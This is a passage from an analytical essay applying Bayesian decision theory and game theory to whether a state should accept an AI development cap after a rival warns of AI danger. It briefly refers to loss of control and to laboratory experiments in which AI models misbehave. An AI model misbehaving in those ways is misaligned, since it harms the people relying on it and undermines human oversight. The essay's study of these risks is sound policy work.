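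B may also want a cap for reasons unrelated to A's warning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race could lead to war as well as to a loss of control. Governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two rivals could each expect to win a war, or fear that the other was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. If avoiding the risk of war were worth 10 to B, its net loss from the cap would halve and its threshold for acting would fall to 20%.

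### The precautionary argument and its abuse

Every threshold falls as L rises. If L were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold for the cap would be 0.4%, and a state with a 1% prior should accept the cap before hearing any warning. For a state at 0.38%, a warning from even a thoroughly discredited sender could change the decision. With q at 0.9, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.09, which raises the state's belief to 0.41%, just above the threshold. The precautionary argument is strongest in this case because it requires only that A's warning have some evidential value.

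*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* defends erring on the side of delay because countries can later recover the benefits they lose by waiting, while deploying too early could at worst cause permanent ruin. The paper cites work by the economist Martin Weitzman and others that favours strong precaution when nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe. The contrast is weaker for a country that is behind. If B expects a cap to hold it in second place until A achieves lasting dominance, it can't recover its losses either, and C may be enormous too.

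A receiver that follows the precautionary argument is also easy to exploit, because A can warn of extinction as easily as it can warn of a recession. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising a large enough reward. If B accepted a cap whenever the claimed loss was large enough, every schemer would claim such a loss, and the claim would stop being evidence.

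Claims about terrible outcomes can also support opposite policies. Bessent fears that China will pull ahead, while Liu Shengyu fears Anthropic's control of advanced AI. If a government had to act on every claim of a sufficiently terrible outcome, it would have as much reason to race as to stop.

B can partly protect itself by setting L on its own. It knows what its survival is worth, so A's rhetoric should affect only p. But B presumably values its survival so highly that the threshold is still low. B can protect itself better by running a small investigation of the claim before committing far more resources to the remedy. If A is scheming to get a cap, it gains nothing when B responds with an experiment, and it loses credibility if the experiment finds nothing.

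### What information is worth

An experiment is worth paying for only if some result would change what B does. Suppose a bare warning has raised B's estimate from 5% to 8.2%, and B is considering the cap in the table. It can first repeat one of A's experiments on its own models. As in the earlier replication example, B's models misbehave with probability 50% if the danger is real and 5% if it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 82, and the experiment would give a positive result in 41 of those and in 46 of the other 918. B has three options:

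- If it refuses the cap without experimenting, it gains and loses nothing.
- If it accepts the cap without experimenting, it saves 50 in 82 cases and pays 20 in all 1,000, an average loss of 15.9.
- If it experiments and accepts the cap only after a positive result, it saves 50 in 41 cases and pays 20 in 87, an average gain of 0.31.

The experiment is therefore worth 0.31 to B. If it costs 0.01, one two-thousandth of the cost of the cap, B should run it. Perfect information would be worth about 2.5, so B should never spend more than that on investigating.

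Without A's warning, the experiment could not have changed B's decision, because a positive result would have raised B's belief from 5% to only 34%, still below the 40% threshold. A warning can therefore justify an experiment even when it is much too weak to justify a cap.

Delay may reduce the value of an experiment. If a tenth of the cap's benefit disappeared while B waited for the result, the experiment would be worth only about 0.1. Sometimes a real danger leaves no time for checking, but B should be wary when A says so, since a schemer would say the same.

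Someone who puts L at 10,000 may not be satisfied with this reply. At a 1% prior, a failed experiment lowers the estimate only to 0.5%, which is still above the 0.4% threshold, so B should accept the cap whatever the result. Two independent failures would lower the estimate to 0.3%, below the threshold. The precautionary argument therefore still holds after one failed experiment if the stakes are high enough, but enough failures would defeat it.

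### A worked example

Suppose B receives five pieces of evidence in turn. The likelihood ratios below are all assumptions. Each one is conditional on the earlier evidence, so B can multiply them.

| What B learns | Assumed ratio | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A issues a bare warning | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.9 | The discount formula with q at 0.5, and from 0.9 to 0.25 for the range |
| A adopts a restriction that also hurts B | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | A schemer would adopt it as readily as an alarmed sender |
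| A adopts a restriction that hurts only A | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.5 | Scheming becomes less likely, but A may still be wrong |
| A third party that may depend on A agrees | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.1 | There is an even chance that it is only repeating A's evidence |
| B's own laboratory replicates A's result | 10 | 3 to 20 | Misbehaviour is much likelier if the danger is real, but B can't be sure how much likelier |

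The restriction that also hurts B can have a ratio below 1 because a measure such as a chip ban may make B more suspicious of the warning that came with it. The next table gives B's estimate of the danger after each step. The brackets give the estimates if every ratio so far is at the bottom or the top of its range.

| After this step | 1% prior | 5% prior | 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | 1.7% (1.1–2.8) | 8% (5–13) | 30% (22–42) |
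| Restriction that also hurts B | 1.7% (1.0–3.1) | 8% (5–14) | 30% (20–44) |
| Restriction that hurts only A | 2.2% (1.0–4.6) | 10% (5–20) | 36% (20–54) |
| Dependent third-party report | 3.2% (1.0–9.2) | 15% (5–35) | 45% (20–72) |
| Replication in B's laboratory | 25% (2.9–67) | 64% (14–91) | 89% (43–98) |

The state with a 5% prior should share incident reports before A says anything. The bare warning raises its estimate above the 6% threshold for regular testing if the warning's likelihood ratio is above about 1.2. The next three steps raise the estimate to 15%, which crosses no other threshold in the table but would be enough for the cap with the quick, reliable exit. Only the replication raises it above 40%.

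Much of this depends on the guesses, but even if each of the first four ratios is at the top of its range, B's estimate reaches only 35%. So nothing A says or gives up, and no report that depends on A, would be enough for B to accept the standard cap. The replication might not be enough either, since it would need a ratio of about 4 with the other ratios at their central values. If the replication failed, B's estimate would drop from 15% to 8%, and B should keep testing and refuse the cap.

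For the state with a 1% prior, the bare warning is just enough to justify sharing incident reports. Nothing else changes what it should do until the replication, which justifies regular testing but not the cap. The state needs a test result to justify regular testing, and it can get one by running a single experiment. Even at a belief of 1.7%, an experiment is worth about 0.05 as a guide to whether to begin regular testing, or five times its assumed cost of 0.01.

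The state with a 20% prior should already be sharing reports and testing. The third-party report moves it past the threshold for the cap. The warning alone would be enough at the top of the range, but at the bottom the state would have to wait for its own replication.

B's starting belief therefore matters more than most of what A does. Starting at 20% rather than 1% makes the odds about 25 times higher, while the first four steps together multiply them by only 3.3. Two advisers who disagree about the cap may interpret A's conduct the same way but start from different beliefs.

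### Why a convinced state might still race

Suppose the replication succeeds and B now puts the danger at 64%. The experiment may also have shown B how powerful AI agents are, and so how much it would lose by accepting the cap. If B doubles its estimate of that loss to 40, the threshold rises to 80% and B should refuse the cap, even though it is far more worried than before.

A second reason applies when B expects A to go ahead regardless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two countries that are already racing to deploy an extremely powerful AI. Suppose deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 30 to the country that deploys first and nothing to the other. If it isn't, each country loses 100. The first to deploy expects to lose 6, while the other expects to lose 20. Both would be better off if neither deployed,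 but each would rather deploy first than let its rival do so.

A worse catastrophe would not make restraint the better choice for B. If each country lost 1,000, B's expected loss would be 186 if it went first and 200 if it held back, so going first would still be better by 14. The catastrophe hurts both countries equally whoever causes it, so its size cancels out of the comparison. In the action threshold, r is zero because B's restraint removes none of the risk if A deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. No value of p is then high enough to justify restraint.

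Fear of catastrophe can even make a country race harder if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. If B believed that its own system had an 80% chance of being safe and A's only 70%, going first would be worth an extra 10 to B if a catastrophe meant a loss of 100, and an extra 100 if it meant a loss of 1,000.

Other models give more reason for hope. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from an AI with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of moving first. According to *Strategic Preemption*, the results differ because the players in that model choose before the race begins, when each can still influence the other. Whether B's belief leads to restraint thus depends partly on whether B thinks A's course is already fixed.

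How far belief must move also depends on how far behind B is. In the earlier model, the leader has a 73% chance of winning and the laggard has 27%. If both raised their estimate of a catastrophe's harm from half the value of a safe win to 1.5 times that value, the leader would stop and the laggard would carry on as before, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If the two countries were level, each would pause only if it expected the other to.

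Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race as a whole is a trust dilemma of this kind. Each side would prefer to stop but races because it expects the other to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would race whatever the other did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote two company heads who seem to see their position this way. Asked in January 2026 if he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, low trust is enough to keep both firms racing, so B needs to trust A's restraint as well as believe in the danger.

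A little experimental evidence suggests that competition can outweigh fear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more careful when the maximum risk to themselves was high, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference. Their measured attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices once the analysis controlled for their position in the race and what had happened earlier. Both pre-registered hypotheses failed, and individuals in an idealized game may behave very differently from governments.

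Sharing the benefits can make restraint more attractive. In the deployment example with a catastrophe cost of 100, guaranteeing the second country 40% of the benefits would remove the rush to deploy. Neither country would deploy until a safe system was worth at least 62.5, the point at which their combined expected benefit covers the costs and the expected harm to both. But B would have to trust a newly dominant A to hand over the 40%, which raises the power-shift problem again.

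Verification can also help by deterring cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that both understand the danger. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%.

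Those payoffs include a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both comply. If the countries saw no danger, Gan's formulas would give payoffs of 2.8 for complying, 2.2 for racing and 4.2 for successful cheating. The chance of getting caught would then have to be 70% to deter cheating, and the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause. In this example, belief in the danger makes the pause worthwhile, but the countries still have to monitor each other. Even with both belief and monitoring, mutual racing remains stable if each country expects the other to race.

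The monitoring also gets harder with time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme can catch up with the frozen frontier faster. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 after two years. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months even at the start, which is too short for a pause to begin. This partly supports Anthropic's claim that safety talks go best when the American lead is large, though that is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Cheaper monitoring would also help. If it cost half as much, even two countries with equal computing power could begin a pause.
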